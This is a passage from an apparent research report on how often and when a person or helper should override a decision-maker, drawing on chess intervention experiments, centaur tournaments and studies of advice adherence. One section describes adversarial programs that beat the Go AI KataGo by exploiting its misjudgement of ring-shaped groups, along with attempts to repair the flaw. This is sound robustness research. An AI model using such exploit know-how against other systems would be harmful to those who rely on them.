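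When helpers had three interventions available, they used all three in only 44% of games. Keren attributes this to White often being ahead from the beginning or reaching a winning position with less help. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since the third intervention must raise White's expected score by at least 0.193, which is impossible if that score is already above 0.807.

Some of the unspent interventions could still have been useful, however. In the stopping example, the threshold falls to zero at the last opportunity, whereas a fixed threshold stays the same throughout the game. Chess players rarely know which opportunity will be the last, so they can't follow this rule exactly, but they could lower their threshold as the game nears its end.

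Keren also suggests setting an average budget over many games, so that the helper could intervene more in difficult games and less in easy ones. Narayanan and colleagues define their budget this way. Their method intervenes whenever the expected improvement exceeds a single threshold, and raising the threshold reduces the number of interventions. Someone supervising many software agents might likewise do better with a budget of twenty interventions a week than with one per job.

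### Advice on a budget outside chess

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, took up a similar problem years before Keren. They called it *action advising*: a trained program watches a beginner and can tell it what to do a limited number of times. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man with a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. They compared four strategies:

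- *Early advising* spends the whole budget at the start.
- *Importance advising* waits for situations where the gap between the best and worst available actions is above a threshold.
- *Mistake correcting* also requires the student to announce its next action, and the teacher speaks up only if that action is wrong.
- *Predictive advising* replaces the announcement with the teacher's guess about what the student will do.

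In one test, early advising made no significant difference to learning, but the same amount of advice helped when the teacher saved it for important situations. Correcting mistakes in those situations helped even more. This makes sense because even in an important situation, advice adds nothing if the student is already about to act correctly, for example by playing the only winning move.

But these experiments measured something different from Keren's. The Pac-Man student learned from the advice and could use it in later games, which is a reason to advise early. The weak engine in the chess experiment learned nothing, so an intervention helped only in the game where it happened.

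Choosing the moment well also required more monitoring. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) found that a teacher who saved corrections for important mistakes had to watch the student for about 90 games before using them all, compared with ten games for a teacher who corrected every mistake from the start. They reduced the monitoring by having the student ask for attention and letting the teacher decide whether to give advice, and the student learned about as well.

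*When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a successor to this work, suggests that choosing carefully matters less when the budget is large. The researchers studied a small language model that learns to use websites and can call on a stronger model after it fails. Their method makes the call only if the stronger model has succeeded on similar tasks. Together with trimming the training examples, this reduced calls by 22.6% on average. The researchers describe the small model's success as comparable, though it fell slightly in three of four comparisons and rose in the other.

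In a replay of 111 failures, the method made 85 calls and got 35 usable demonstrations, compared with an expected 31 from random calls. This advantage is much smaller than in chess, but the 85 calls covered over three-quarters of the failures, so random selection would also find most of the useful ones. A chess helper that can intervene only once or twice in a game has far more to gain from being selective.

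Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibration Is Not Control* that the expected gain from intervening should trigger an intervention. Many systems instead call for help when failure looks likely. In a hopeless chess position, for example, the risk of losing is very high but no move will help. The researchers returned software agents to the same point in a task and tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. Among the cases with a high predicted risk of failure, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. The risk score didn't distinguish between these cases, and making it more accurate as a probability didn't help.

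They then tested both triggers on 300 new tasks, with a stronger AI model available to take over. The system that used risk handed over 48% of the tasks and succeeded on 37%. The one trained on the results of intervening handed over only 35% and succeeded on 45%. The improvement was small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was the same model checking its own answer, so even well-timed interventions had little to add.

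Limiting consultations produces a similar pattern. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) let AI agents ask simulated customers only one to three questions per task. The agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward they had earned with unlimited questions. But agents with no limit asked only 2.84 questions on average, and some of the reward would have come without any questions, which weakens the evidence that a few moments hold most of the value.

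### What changes when a person corrects an engine

Keren's scores don't directly predict what even a human cheat would gain, because the weak engines stand in for people, who are worse at turning an advantage into a win. He compared the engines' games with online games between humans rated 1500 to 1520. When White had a corrected expected score of 0.75 at move 30, the engines went on to average 0.81 and the humans 0.64. Over all the positions he lists, the humans averaged about 0.08 less. Subtracting this from the 0.705 for one Bellman intervention gives a rough human score of 0.63, so the gain shrinks from 0.19 to about 0.11. Even that may be too high, because the gap between engines and humans tended to be larger when White had a bigger advantage, which a well-chosen intervention is meant to produce.

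When a person corrects a stronger engine, this problem goes away, because the engine plays the rest of the game and is very good at turning an advantage into a win. But the gains should be much smaller than in Keren's experiment, because a top engine makes few mistakes that a person could correct.

An early override uses up one that might have been worth more later, whether the person or the engine is stronger. Most of the value probably still comes from a few moments, and it may be even more concentrated when the engine is stronger. If the engine's move is as good as or better than the person's in nearly every position, the person can improve on it only in the rare exceptions.

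Suppose instead that, in the three-opportunity example, the expected gains from overriding are spread evenly between −0.3 and +0.1, so most overrides would make things worse. Overriding at a random moment now loses 0.10 on average. The best thresholds for the three opportunities are about 0.022, 0.013 and 0, in that order, and using them gives an expected gain of only 0.03. In 47% of games, the person should never override. An unused intervention was often a missed opportunity with Keren's helper, but here it is frequently the right choice, so having an override left near the end of the game is no reason to use it.

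Even the gain of 0.03 assumes that the person knows the expected gain of each override. The chess helper could estimate this from thousands of finished games and its own stronger play, but a weaker player has to guess. Saving the override for the moment that looks best is therefore risky, since that moment may look best only because the person has badly misjudged the position.

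## Choosing an action that someone else must follow up

The best move in theory can be the wrong intervention, even at a well-chosen moment, because the default decision-maker plays the rest of the game. A move that needs precise follow-up may do harm if that player can't provide it.

Suppose a strong helper can make one move for a club player and is choosing between two. A knight sacrifice wins by force, but only if the player then finds three difficult moves. If the player misses any of them, the expected score drops to 0.20. A quiet alternative would lead to a draw between perfect players, but players at this level average 0.60 from the resulting position. If the player finds each difficult move 70% of the time, they will find all three only 34% of the time. The sacrifice then has an expected score of 0.34 × 1 + 0.66 × 0.20, or about 0.47, so the quiet move is better for this player. For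 someone who finds each difficult move 95% of the time, the sacrifice has an expected score of 0.89, and the helper should play it.

### Two values for one position

Narayanan and colleagues describe this difference with two versions of the expected score. Let V_P(*s*) be the expected score from position *s* under perfect play, and V_H(*s*) the expected score if the actual player continues with their usual policy, π_H. Q_P(*s*, *a*) is the expected score after playing move *a* in position *s* and continuing perfectly, and Q_H(*s*, *a*) is the expected score if the actual player continues instead. In the example, the sacrifice has a Q_P of 1 and a Q_H of 0.47, while the quiet move has a Q_P of 0.50 and a Q_H of 0.60.

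The gain from overriding the player with move *a* is

Δ(*s*, *a*) = Q_H(*s*, *a*) − V_H(*s*).

If the helper intervenes only once, the player makes every later move, so the helper should choose the move with the highest Q_H. A conventional engine instead recommends the move with the highest Q_P. If the club player would have averaged 0.52 without help, the quiet move raises that average by 0.08. The sacrifice lowers it by 0.05, so it is worse than not intervening, even though it is theoretically perfect.

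A perfect player already chooses the move with the highest value, so Δ is never above zero. Real players often choose a move that is worse than another available move, given how they will continue, and the helper can improve on these choices.

### Testing the rule in chess

To use this rule, the helper must estimate how a particular kind of player will continue. Narayanan and colleagues trained a neural network on 256 million positions from fast online games, with player ratings spread evenly between 400 and 2800. Given a position and a rating, the network predicts which moves a player of that strength might make and how the game will probably end. Their method, *Valuemax*, picks the move with the best predicted result for a player with that rating.

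They first tested it on 500,000 positions from real games, 100,000 each at ratings of 800, 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400. From each position they compared the move the person had played, Stockfish's choice and Valuemax's choice. The network then played both sides to the end of the game 64 times. Valuemax did best at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish was more than two percentage points at 800 but only about 0.3 at 2400, because stronger players come closer to the perfect continuation that Stockfish's choice assumes.

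The simulation favours Valuemax to some extent, because the same network chose the moves and then played the part of the human. It mostly shows how much the rule would gain if the network predicted people's play accurately. The network also played the opponent at the same rating, so some of the gain may come from setting problems that a weak opponent fails to solve, rather than from making the game easier for the player.

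Allowing several interventions changes which move is best, because the helper may return to make one of the difficult follow-up moves. Ideally, the helper would calculate each move's value using the mix of human and helper moves that will follow, but this is hard because the mix depends on the helper's own later choices. Valuemax instead assumes that the human will make all the remaining moves, which is a reasonable approximation if interventions are rare.

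In simulated full games, this approximation worked at larger budgets when the players were weaker. For players rated 800, Valuemax did better than Stockfish's choices with budgets of up to about 50% of moves, or 20 moves in a 40-move game. For players rated 2400, it did better only up to about 5%, or two moves. With large budgets, Stockfish's choices were better at every rating. In the extreme case where the helper makes every move, it has no reason to allow for a human's weaknesses.

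### Real players

Narayanan and colleagues then recruited 20 people from local chess clubs, who played 600 games in total. Each game began just after a move chosen by Valuemax, by Stockfish or by the human player in the original game. The participant played on against the network, with three minutes on the clock and two extra seconds per move.

Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after Valuemax's moves than after either alternative. In the lowest group, rated 800 to 1600, the difference was more than 35 percentage points. Among the seven players rated 2000 to 2400, Valuemax had no advantage over Stockfish.

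These differences are far larger than anyone should expect in ordinary games, because the researchers selected positions where the network predicted that Valuemax would beat both Stockfish's move and typical human play by at least 20 points. Detecting the average differences from the simulation could have taken tens of thousands of games. The study therefore tests whether the effect exists in people, but gives little idea of how often it matters.

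The selection may also help explain the result for strong players. At 2400 the average predicted advantage was only 0.3 points, so a position with a predicted advantage of 20 is very unusual, and the network may have been wrong about it. Narayanan and colleagues note that strong human play is especially hard to model. If the network underestimates how well strong players handle complicated positions, Valuemax will steer them away from good moves that they could have followed up.

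Participants also could not reject a move, because it was already on the board, so the study is a good test of overrides but not of advice.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) shows more directly how a weaker move can help a partner. In its "tag team" chess games, each side had a strong engine and a weak one, and a coin flip before every move decided which of them would play it. The weak engine, Maia, imitates people rated 1100 on the website Lichess, about the 20th percentile of players there. One team's strong engine was Leela, a powerful conventional program. The other team's strong engine looked two moves ahead, one by each side, and averaged over which engine might make each move.

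The partner-aware engine's team took 66.5% of the points, although the engine scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Its own moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning probability, compared with 1.16 for Leela's, but its weak partner's moves lost only 3.37, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. Its team was therefore 0.21 percentage points per move worse than Leela's on the strong engines' moves and 0.84 better on the weak players' moves. Some of this gain came from leading the opposing Maia into mistakes, which Hamade and colleagues call "tricking" and measured separately from helping.

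These figures show that a good partner needs a different skill from a good solo player, but they don't show what one or two interventions could achieve, because the strong engine made about half the moves. Human experts also adapt to weaker partners. In "hand and brain" chess, one player names a type of piece and a weaker teammate decides how to move it. According to Hamade and colleagues, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that he often picks weaker moves in this game to suit his partner.

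### Advice that people only partly follow

An adviser has a further problem, because the person may take one recommendation and ignore the next. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model this with an adherence level θ. At each step, the person follows the algorithm with probability θ and otherwise does what they would normally do:

π_eff = θ·π_alg + (1 − θ)·π_base.

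Partly following good advice can give a worse result than either ignoring it or following it completely. In the paper's simplest example, an algorithm recommends a new treatment to a doctor. The treatment is slightly better than the usual one if the doctor also follows the algorithm's next recommendation, but if the doctor falls back on their own habits at that stage, they do lasting harm. The results below use one set of numbers from the paper.

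| How often the doctor follows the advice | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.500 |
| Half the time | 0.275 |
| 90% of the time | 0.455 |
| 95% of the time | 0.500 |
| Always | 0.550 |

A doctor who follows this advice nine times out of ten does worse than one who never sees it, because the doctor sometimes takes the first step, which leads to a situation they handle badly, and then does not take the second. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that such losses can be arbitrarily large in some problems at any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1.

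Their remedy is to choose the best recommendations given how often the person will follow them and what the person will do otherwise. If the algorithm is right about both, its advice can't make the expected result worse than the person's usual practice. They also show that planning for the lowest plausible adherence level protects against the worst case when the true level is uncertain.

In simulations, an adviser that ignored partial adherence lost up to 13.34% of the achievable return in a machine-maintenance problem and up to 6.52% in a simplified medical one. The medical loss was that large only when the patient's default was always a low dose. It was at most 0.97% when the default was a medium dose and close to zero when it was a high dose. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on what happens when the person doesn't follow the advice.

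Greater obedience doesn't always solve the problem. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) found this in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, using a computer game about running a kitchen. Players assigned chopping, cooking and plating to virtual workers and tried to finish four burgers in as few steps as possible. After two rounds, the chef left, leaving only a sous-chef and a server. The best strategy then took 34 steps.

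An algorithm selected the tip "Server should cook twice" by estimating its value assuming perfect play afterward. By the last round, 19% of people who saw this tip had found the best strategy, compared with under 1% in every other group. Another tip, "Sous-chef should plate twice", was also part of the best strategy, but people who saw it did worse than people who got no tip. They apparently couldn't work out how to fit it into the rest of their play.

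In a follow-up experiment with 1,496 people, paying players to use the better tip raised compliance in the last round by 18% but saved only 0.4 steps. Combining payment with a message that successful players had followed the tip raised compliance by 13% and saved almost no steps. More people followed the tip, but many still hadn't learned how to adjust their other actions to it.

Lee and Sinchaisri, in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, examined comments from 247 people who had seen the better tip. One player tried it immediately, needed 41 steps, and then ignored it for three rounds that took 38 steps each. Another ignored it for two rounds of 38 steps, then followed it for two rounds and finished each in 34. The first player's decision to drop the tip was reasonable given the 41-step round, even though the tip was correct.

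The better tip succeeded even though the algorithm that chose it assumed perfect continuation, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Narayanan and colleagues' rule. The kitchen players saw the same tip for four rounds and could learn how to use it. A chess player who receives one unexplained move has to follow it up immediately, so the helper has much more reason to choose a move the player can already handle.

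### When an engine has to continue a person's plan

The roles are reversed when a person overrides a stronger chess engine, because the engine makes the moves that follow. By the same rule, the person's best choice is the move with the best expected result if the engine plays on. None of the experiments above tested this arrangement, so this conclusion is an inference.

In most positions, allowing for the engine's weaknesses should make little difference. Valuemax's average advantage was already tiny for players rated 2400, and a top engine is much closer to perfect play than they are.

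A person should override the engine only when it has misjudged the position, but an engine that misjudges a position on move 20 will probably still misjudge it on move 21. The engine also chooses each move by evaluating the current position, with no information about why the person made the previous move. If the person gives up a pawn to begin a long attack, the engine may try to win the pawn back on its next move.

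Suppose the engine's own choice would give an expected score of 0.55. A person has a three-move plan that would raise this to 0.70 if completed but lower it to 0.50 if abandoned after one or two moves. The person makes the first move. The engine then has a 50% chance of playing the second move and, if it does, a 50% chance of playing the third. It therefore completes the plan 25% of the time, and the override gives an expected score of 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.55, the same as not intervening. With three overrides, the person could carry out the whole plan and gain 0.15, but that is only 0.05 per override.

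Edwards avoided this difficulty in the correspondence game where he rejected castling and prepared a rook move instead. He chose every move himself, so he could also choose the moves that made the rook move work. If he had been allowed only one override, an engine that preferred castling might have continued in a way that wasted his preparation.

A person who can override only a few moves should therefore prefer overrides whose benefit doesn't depend on the engine continuing the same plan. Refusing to trade queens doesn't qualify if the engine can offer the same trade on its next move. The benefit of a pawn move that permanently closes part of the board is more likely to last. The person can also have the engine play on from the new position many times to see whether it abandons the plan. If the engine plays both sides, the scores may be misleading, because it may misjudge the position in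 the same way for each.

The closest direct evidence comes from *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025), which gave language models part of another model's correct reasoning on mathematics problems and let them continue. The models often abandoned that reasoning for a wrong approach, sometimes even after the supplied text had reached the right answer. Reasoning from a stronger model didn't necessarily help more. The small model Qwen3-1.7B gained no more from the much larger Qwen3-235B than from other models. Because the reasoning came from models rather than people, the study shows only that a system can abandon a correct start, not how often a strong system would abandon a person's.

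The researchers also inserted misleading reasoning to see whether the models could recover. When the models kept their own opening paragraph, which restated the question, all but two recovered more than 83.5% of the time on average. This ability limits the damage from a bad intervention, but a system that readily returns to its own approach may also discard helpful guidance.

Unlike a chess player, someone supervising a software agent can explain the plan. If the person only edits one file to use a different database, the agent may undo the edit two steps later. The person can instead tell the agent to use that database for the rest of the job, but may still need to check that it does.

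## Recognising the cases in which the weaker partner is right

Overriding an engine helps only if the person's move is better than the engine's own, however well the engine follows it up. Suppose an engine and a club player disagree in 100 positions, and the club player has the better move in five. Always following the engine misses those five moves, but always following the player gives up 95 better moves to gain them. The team can beat the engine only if somebody can tell in which positions the player is right.

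*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) measured how much a chess team could gain by choosing well between its members, and how much of that gain practical methods could achieve. The study was inspired by a series of tournaments between 2005 and 2008, in which people working with engines finished ahead of engines playing alone.

### Two players and a manager

The team consisted of Maia, the program that imitates human players, and Leela, which learned chess only by playing against itself. This version of Maia was rated about 1900, a strong amateur level. Leela usually searches many possible continuations before it moves, but here both programs played without search. Their opponent was Stockfish.

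Both programs proposed a move in every position. If they agreed, the team played that move, and if they differed, a "manager" picked one of the two. The manager could not play a third move, so anything it added came from choosing well. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared three managers:

- The *engine manager* was a strong version of Stockfish. It evaluated both moves and picked the one with the higher score.
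- The *trained manager* was a neural network that saw the position but not the proposed moves. To train it, the researchers returned to positions where Maia and Leela had disagreed and played each move out to the end of the game, with the current manager making the later choices. The results of those games trained the next version.
- The *oracle* looked ahead. After each of the two moves, it simulated the rest of the game once, with the better of the two players facing the actual opponent. It then chose the move that had led to the better result.

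In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. Each team played 1,000 games, starting from 500 openings with both colours.

| Who chose the moves | Average score | Gain over Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 | −0.05 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | 0 |
| Engine manager, shallowest search | 0.4775 | +0.08 |
| Engine manager, best result with deeper search | 0.501 | +0.10 |
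| Trained manager | 0.5435 | +0.14 |
| Oracle | 0.799 | +0.40 |

All three managers produced synergy. Choosing between the two players at random did not, and gave a score between their individual scores. The best engine manager achieved about a quarter of the oracle's gain, and the trained manager achieved a little over a third.

With 1,000 games, each score has a margin of error of up to about 0.03. The trained manager's lead of 0.04 over the best engine manager is therefore fairly modest, although Shoresh and Loewenstein report that it is statistically significant.

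### Why a stronger judge helped so little

At its deepest search setting, the engine manager would have scored 0.942 playing the games itself, but the team scored only about 0.50 when the manager chose between two moves from other players. The two-move limit does not fully explain the low score, because the oracle had the same limit and reached 0.80.

Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute the engine manager's error to the "curse of knowledge", experts' tendency to overestimate what less expert people will manage. The manager scored each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, which is like recommending a knight sacrifice to a club player who can't follow it up. Searching deeper doesn't correct the error, because it improves the engine's predictions of its own play but not of Maia's or Leela's.

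The trained manager learned from the results of games that Maia and Leela had played to the end, so those results reflected both players' weaknesses. The researchers examined which squares the manager's network gave most weight to. It favoured squares with pieces on them, especially pieces under attack, so it had picked up some chess without being taught the rules. But it gave no special weight to the squares involved in Maia's or Leela's preferred moves. It had apparently learned which kinds of position suited each player, not which move was better. This evidence is indirect, because the weight a network gives to a square doesn't show how it uses the information.

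A person would find this knowledge more useful as a rule, such as "trust the human-like player in endgames". The researchers looked for one by comparing 15 features of the positions that the trained manager gave to each player. Maia's positions came later in the game on average, and the team led by about 5.5 points of material in them, compared with one point in Leela's. (Traditionally, a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine.) However, the two sets of positions overlapped heavily on every feature. A large network that combined all 15 features still scored 0.47, but a simple weighted sum chose the same player every time.

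So a short checklist would probably not have worked. Older chess programs were easier to characterize. According to Shoresh and Loewenstein, in tests published in 1982 machines were better at tactics and people were better at positional questions, particularly those involving pawns.

### When one partner is much stronger

The researchers then paired the same Maia with three increasingly strong versions of Leela. They also strengthened the opponent each time, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. Maia was the weaker partner in these teams, like a person working with a stronger engine.

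With the weakest of the three new Leelas, both practical managers still improved on Leela alone, but only slightly. The engine manager also did better than the trained one, reversing the earlier ranking. This weakens the paper's suggestion that knowing the players matters more than knowing chess. That suggestion may be true only when the players are about equally good. With the two stronger Leelas, neither practical manager produced any synergy.

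The oracle still made considerable gains at all three levels, and it chose Maia's moves less often than the other managers did. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that the weaker partner's contribution comes from a small number of high-impact decisions. A manager that learns from examples will see very few such decisions, and it will nearly always be right if it just picks the stronger player.

A manager that finds a case in which Maia, the weaker partner, is right can easily lose the benefit by also following Maia when it is wrong. If Maia's move would gain 0.20 in one of 40 disagreements and lose 0.02 in each of the others, following Maia in the good case and in a quarter of the rest would lose about as much as it gained.

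The researchers acknowledge that the oracle's preference for the stronger partner may be partly an artifact of its simulations. These let the stronger player make all the later moves, which could favour moves that suit that player. The valuable decisions are probably still rare.

### How much of the gap anyone could close

The oracle had access to the opponent's policy, so it could find out how this particular version of Stockfish would reply, which a person in a real game can't do. It could therefore pick an objectively poor move because the opponent would answer it badly.

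The oracle could also benefit from luck, as in Keren's test that counted only the better of two results. If two equally good moves each led to a win 40% of the time, independently, someone who saw both results in advance could pick a winning game 64% of the time. The oracle had a similar opportunity at every disagreement. If the programs always respond to the same position in the same way, it could then repeat a winning line in the real game.

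Shoresh and Loewenstein call the oracle's score a lower bound on the best possible result, because a full oracle would search every continuation instead of one per move. This is true for a manager that knows exactly how everyone will play, but a manager without that knowledge may be unable to reach 0.799. The experiment can't show how much of the gap between 0.54 and 0.80 better judgment would close.

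No real people took part either. Maia correctly predicts a person's move more than half the time, and the researchers checked that it kept some human habits when it played in a team, such as favouring captures and checks. But unlike a person, Maia can't spend longer on a difficult position or explain why it would give up a pawn.

The experiment also separated thinking of a move from deciding whether it is better than the engine's, two jobs that a person usually has to do alone. Even the shallowest engine manager was probably stronger than either of the equally matched players, since an older Stockfish searching to the same depth beat them both. A person judging a machine stronger than themselves would therefore probably do worse than these managers, unless the person knew something specific about the machine's mistakes.

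### Chess positions that engines misjudge

Chess players call a defensive arrangement a *fortress* if the opponent can't break through it even with a large material advantage. A person can often see that the attacker can't get through, but an engine may examine billions of continuations, find that the attacker still has the extra pieces at the end of each one, and score the position as winning.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a computer championship game in which a version of Leela saved a lost position against Stockfish by building a fortress. In one position, only one king move would hold the draw. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and gave the attacking side a score of +7, which normally means an easy win. Its score then stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A newer network by the same researchers gave the correct king move a probability of 93% and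 put the chance of a draw at 76%.

In this game another engine recognized the fortress, so no person had to. That engine's network is a transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board, and the researchers describe its understanding as closer to a human's than a conventional engine's. Someone who wants to know when Stockfish is wrong could therefore start with positions where a different kind of engine disagrees with it. This leaves far fewer positions to check, but the person still has to work out which engine is right.

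*Diversifying AI* (2023) gathers more of these positions into a challenge set. In one, Black faces checkmate but has many moves that delay it. Most engines struggle with this, while a person can see that the delays won't help. Some of the positions are hard for people too. One fortress contains extra pieces that make it "strangely difficult to visualise", and one puzzle is known for defeating grandmasters as well as engines. The positions are in the set because they are difficult for engines, so they can't show how often a person would find such an opportunity in an ordinary game.

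### A blind spot in Go and the attempts to repair it

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, plays far above human level on average, but it has had serious trouble with groups that form a ring.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported this weakness. The researchers trained a program, the "adversary", only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, while KataGo wrongly treats the ring as safe. The adversary could win even when KataGo used ten million steps of search per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs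 without a computer's help.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that an adversarial program beat a 2022 version of KataGo 97% of the time. Yet the program plays Go so badly that it loses to human amateurs. An amateur can therefore correctly handle positions that KataGo gets wrong, despite being much weaker overall.

However, a program originally found this weakness after extensive training, rather than people noticing a mistake while watching KataGo. People then understood what the program was doing, and once Go players online knew what to look for, they found further examples themselves.

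KataGo's developer, David Wu, offers an explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group of stones survives if it encloses enough secure empty points. A shortcut for judging whether a point is secure works for nearly all groups but fails for rings. Wu says rings can fool people at first too, but people usually grasp the idea after a few examples. A neural network needs many more, and its training games very rarely contain such groups.

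Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of repairing the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to start a small share of its training games from hand-written ring positions. The second was to run nine rounds in which an adversary searched for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. The third was to train a new Go program based on a transformer. The researchers then trained or adapted an adversary against each defended program.

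| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Hand-written training positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The defended programs used 65,536 steps of search per move in all of these games. Training on known attacks worked well against those attacks, but small changes to the ring's size or the stones inside it were enough to defeat the programs again. These changes make the position no harder for a person to defend.

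The researchers also found another weakness in a KataGo network that had trained on ring positions. It would give away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from capturing a stone back. An adversary that exploited this won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 steps of search, but won less often when KataGo used more. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, Wu explains that this mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than the misjudged rings. Letting the engine search longer is therefore an easy first check before overriding it, but it won't reveal every weakness.

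More recent work has reduced the problem. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined transformer layers with conventional layers, which process small areas of the board at a time. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the original adversary succeeded 70% of the time against a conventional network and 24% of the time against the combined one. However, the adversary had not trained against the new network, and Tseng and colleagues' defences also looked much better before they faced a new opponent.

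KataGo's developers released their first official version with transformer support in July 2026 and began using transformers to generate training games in late August. They describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient, but have not announced a fix for the problem with rings. The switch to transformers alone is not good evidence that the problem is fixed, because Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost 78% of its games against an adversary.

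In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because the training examples cannot cover all the combinations of ring size, surrounding stones and empty points.

None of these studies had a person override KataGo during a game, but they suggest how someone might do it. In 2022, a person who saw KataGo relying on a large ring had a good reason to look for a move that would protect it. Today the same warning sign would usually be a false alarm, so the person would have to work out whether that particular ring was in danger while there was still time to save it. The situation would also rarely arise unless the opponent was deliberately trying to create it.

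## Human and engine teams in chess from 1998 to 2026

Most of the chess experiments described so far used programs in place of people. In tournaments, people have played alongside engines since 1998. Over that time engines went from about as strong as the best humans to far stronger, so the results give some idea of how the value of human input changes as a system improves. But nobody designed these tournaments as experiments, and most lack the comparisons an experiment would have.

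### Two grandmasters with a computer each

Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he tried playing with a computer as his partner, in a format he called advanced chess. He hoped to create "the highest level of chess ever played" (Kasparov, 2010, *The Chess Master and the Computer*). In León, Spain, he played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, and each man had a PC running chess software of his choice.

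Kasparov and Topalov drew 3–3 when both played with computers, a month after Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. They also caught blunders, which let him concentrate on strategy. He still considered the games far from perfect, partly because the players had little time to consult their computers.

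Ten games are too few to measure an effect, but the explanation makes sense, since giving both players the same tactical help should make their own tactical skill matter less. The match couldn't show synergy, because neither player faced a computer playing alone. In the newspaper column *Chess*, Polhill (1998) called the match an "utterly futile exercise" and thought the only decent chess came in the five-minute playoff, when neither player had time to use his laptop.

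Kasparov wasn't clearly weaker than his engine. As late as 2003 he drew matches against two leading programs. His experience in 1998 is therefore little evidence of what happens when a weak player corrects a strong machine.

### The freestyle tournaments

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. It was the first of eight such events between 2005 and 2008, known as the PAL/CSS tournaments after their sponsor and organiser. By 2005 the best machines were stronger than nearly all human players. According to Behavioral Scientist, a supercomputer played six games that year against the world's seventh-ranked player, winning five and drawing one.

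Kasparov reports that teams of humans and machines dominated the strongest computers in a 2005 tournament. Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs using three computers. In his view, their skill at "coaching" the computers to look deeply into positions outweighed both the grandmasters' understanding of chess and other teams' faster hardware.

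Kasparov concluded more broadly that a weak player with a machine and a good process can beat a strong computer playing alone and, more surprisingly, a strong player who has a machine but a worse process. Many writers on human-AI teams have repeated this conclusion.

One tournament is weak evidence for this claim. Nobody measured the quality of each team's process beforehand, and if the winners' process counts as better because they won, the claim is true by definition. The amateurs also had three computers, so some of their advantage may have come from hardware. A proper test would give the same people the same machines and change only how they used them. Results also varied between tournaments, and an entry running Hydra won the second one.

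### What the human partners did

Centaur players had several jobs, and most of them didn't involve finding a better move than the engine's.

One human contribution was preparing openings. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards describes searching databases of past games, engine evaluations and opponents' habits before a game begins. He chose one opening in the 32nd world final partly because his opponent had previously handled it inaccurately. An engine that evaluates only the position on the board would not choose an opening for that reason.

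Players also decided which moves the computer should examine for longer. In a 2017 game, Edwards used a bishop move that he had prepared. People and engines had missed its strength because a shallow search suggests that Black can win a piece. A deeper search finds that White then has a winning bishop sacrifice. Edwards calls his idea "human inspired and computer confirmed". Checking an idea this way is much safer than playing it on instinct, because the engine can reject most bad ideas before the player uses them.

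Human players also chose between engines. The economist Tyler Cowen recalls in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) that the human usually decided which program to follow when the programs recommended different moves, rather than adding their own chess judgment. This resembles a consultation, since the person can see from the differing recommendations when to step in, and can choose well without being able to find either move themselves.

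Finally, a player could overrule the engines and play a different move. Only this job required the player to have a better move than the engines, which may help explain why amateurs could do well.

### How often they overruled the engine

In a 2017 Behavioral Scientist article, Jason Collins made the often-repeated claim that the best freestyle players overrule their machine only "a handful of times a game", while grandmasters interfere too often. He gives no count and cites no source for that sentence. Nearby, he credits Cowen's book *Average Is Over* for the observation that top team members were typically about as strong as a good club player. The claim about overrides may come from the same book, but Collins doesn't say so.

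Published games record the moves played but not what each player's engine recommended at the time, so it would be hard to check from them whether a player overruled an engine. If a player ran three engines that suggested three different moves, it isn't even clear what would count as overruling them.

The phrase also makes intervention sound rarer than it is. In the centaur games collected for *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023), each side made about 50 moves on average. A team that made five overrides in such a game would be intervening on 10% of its moves, twice the example budget of 5% at the start of this report. The claim is plausible, but it is an impression and shouldn't be used to set an intervention budget.

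### Comparing the teams with engines playing alone

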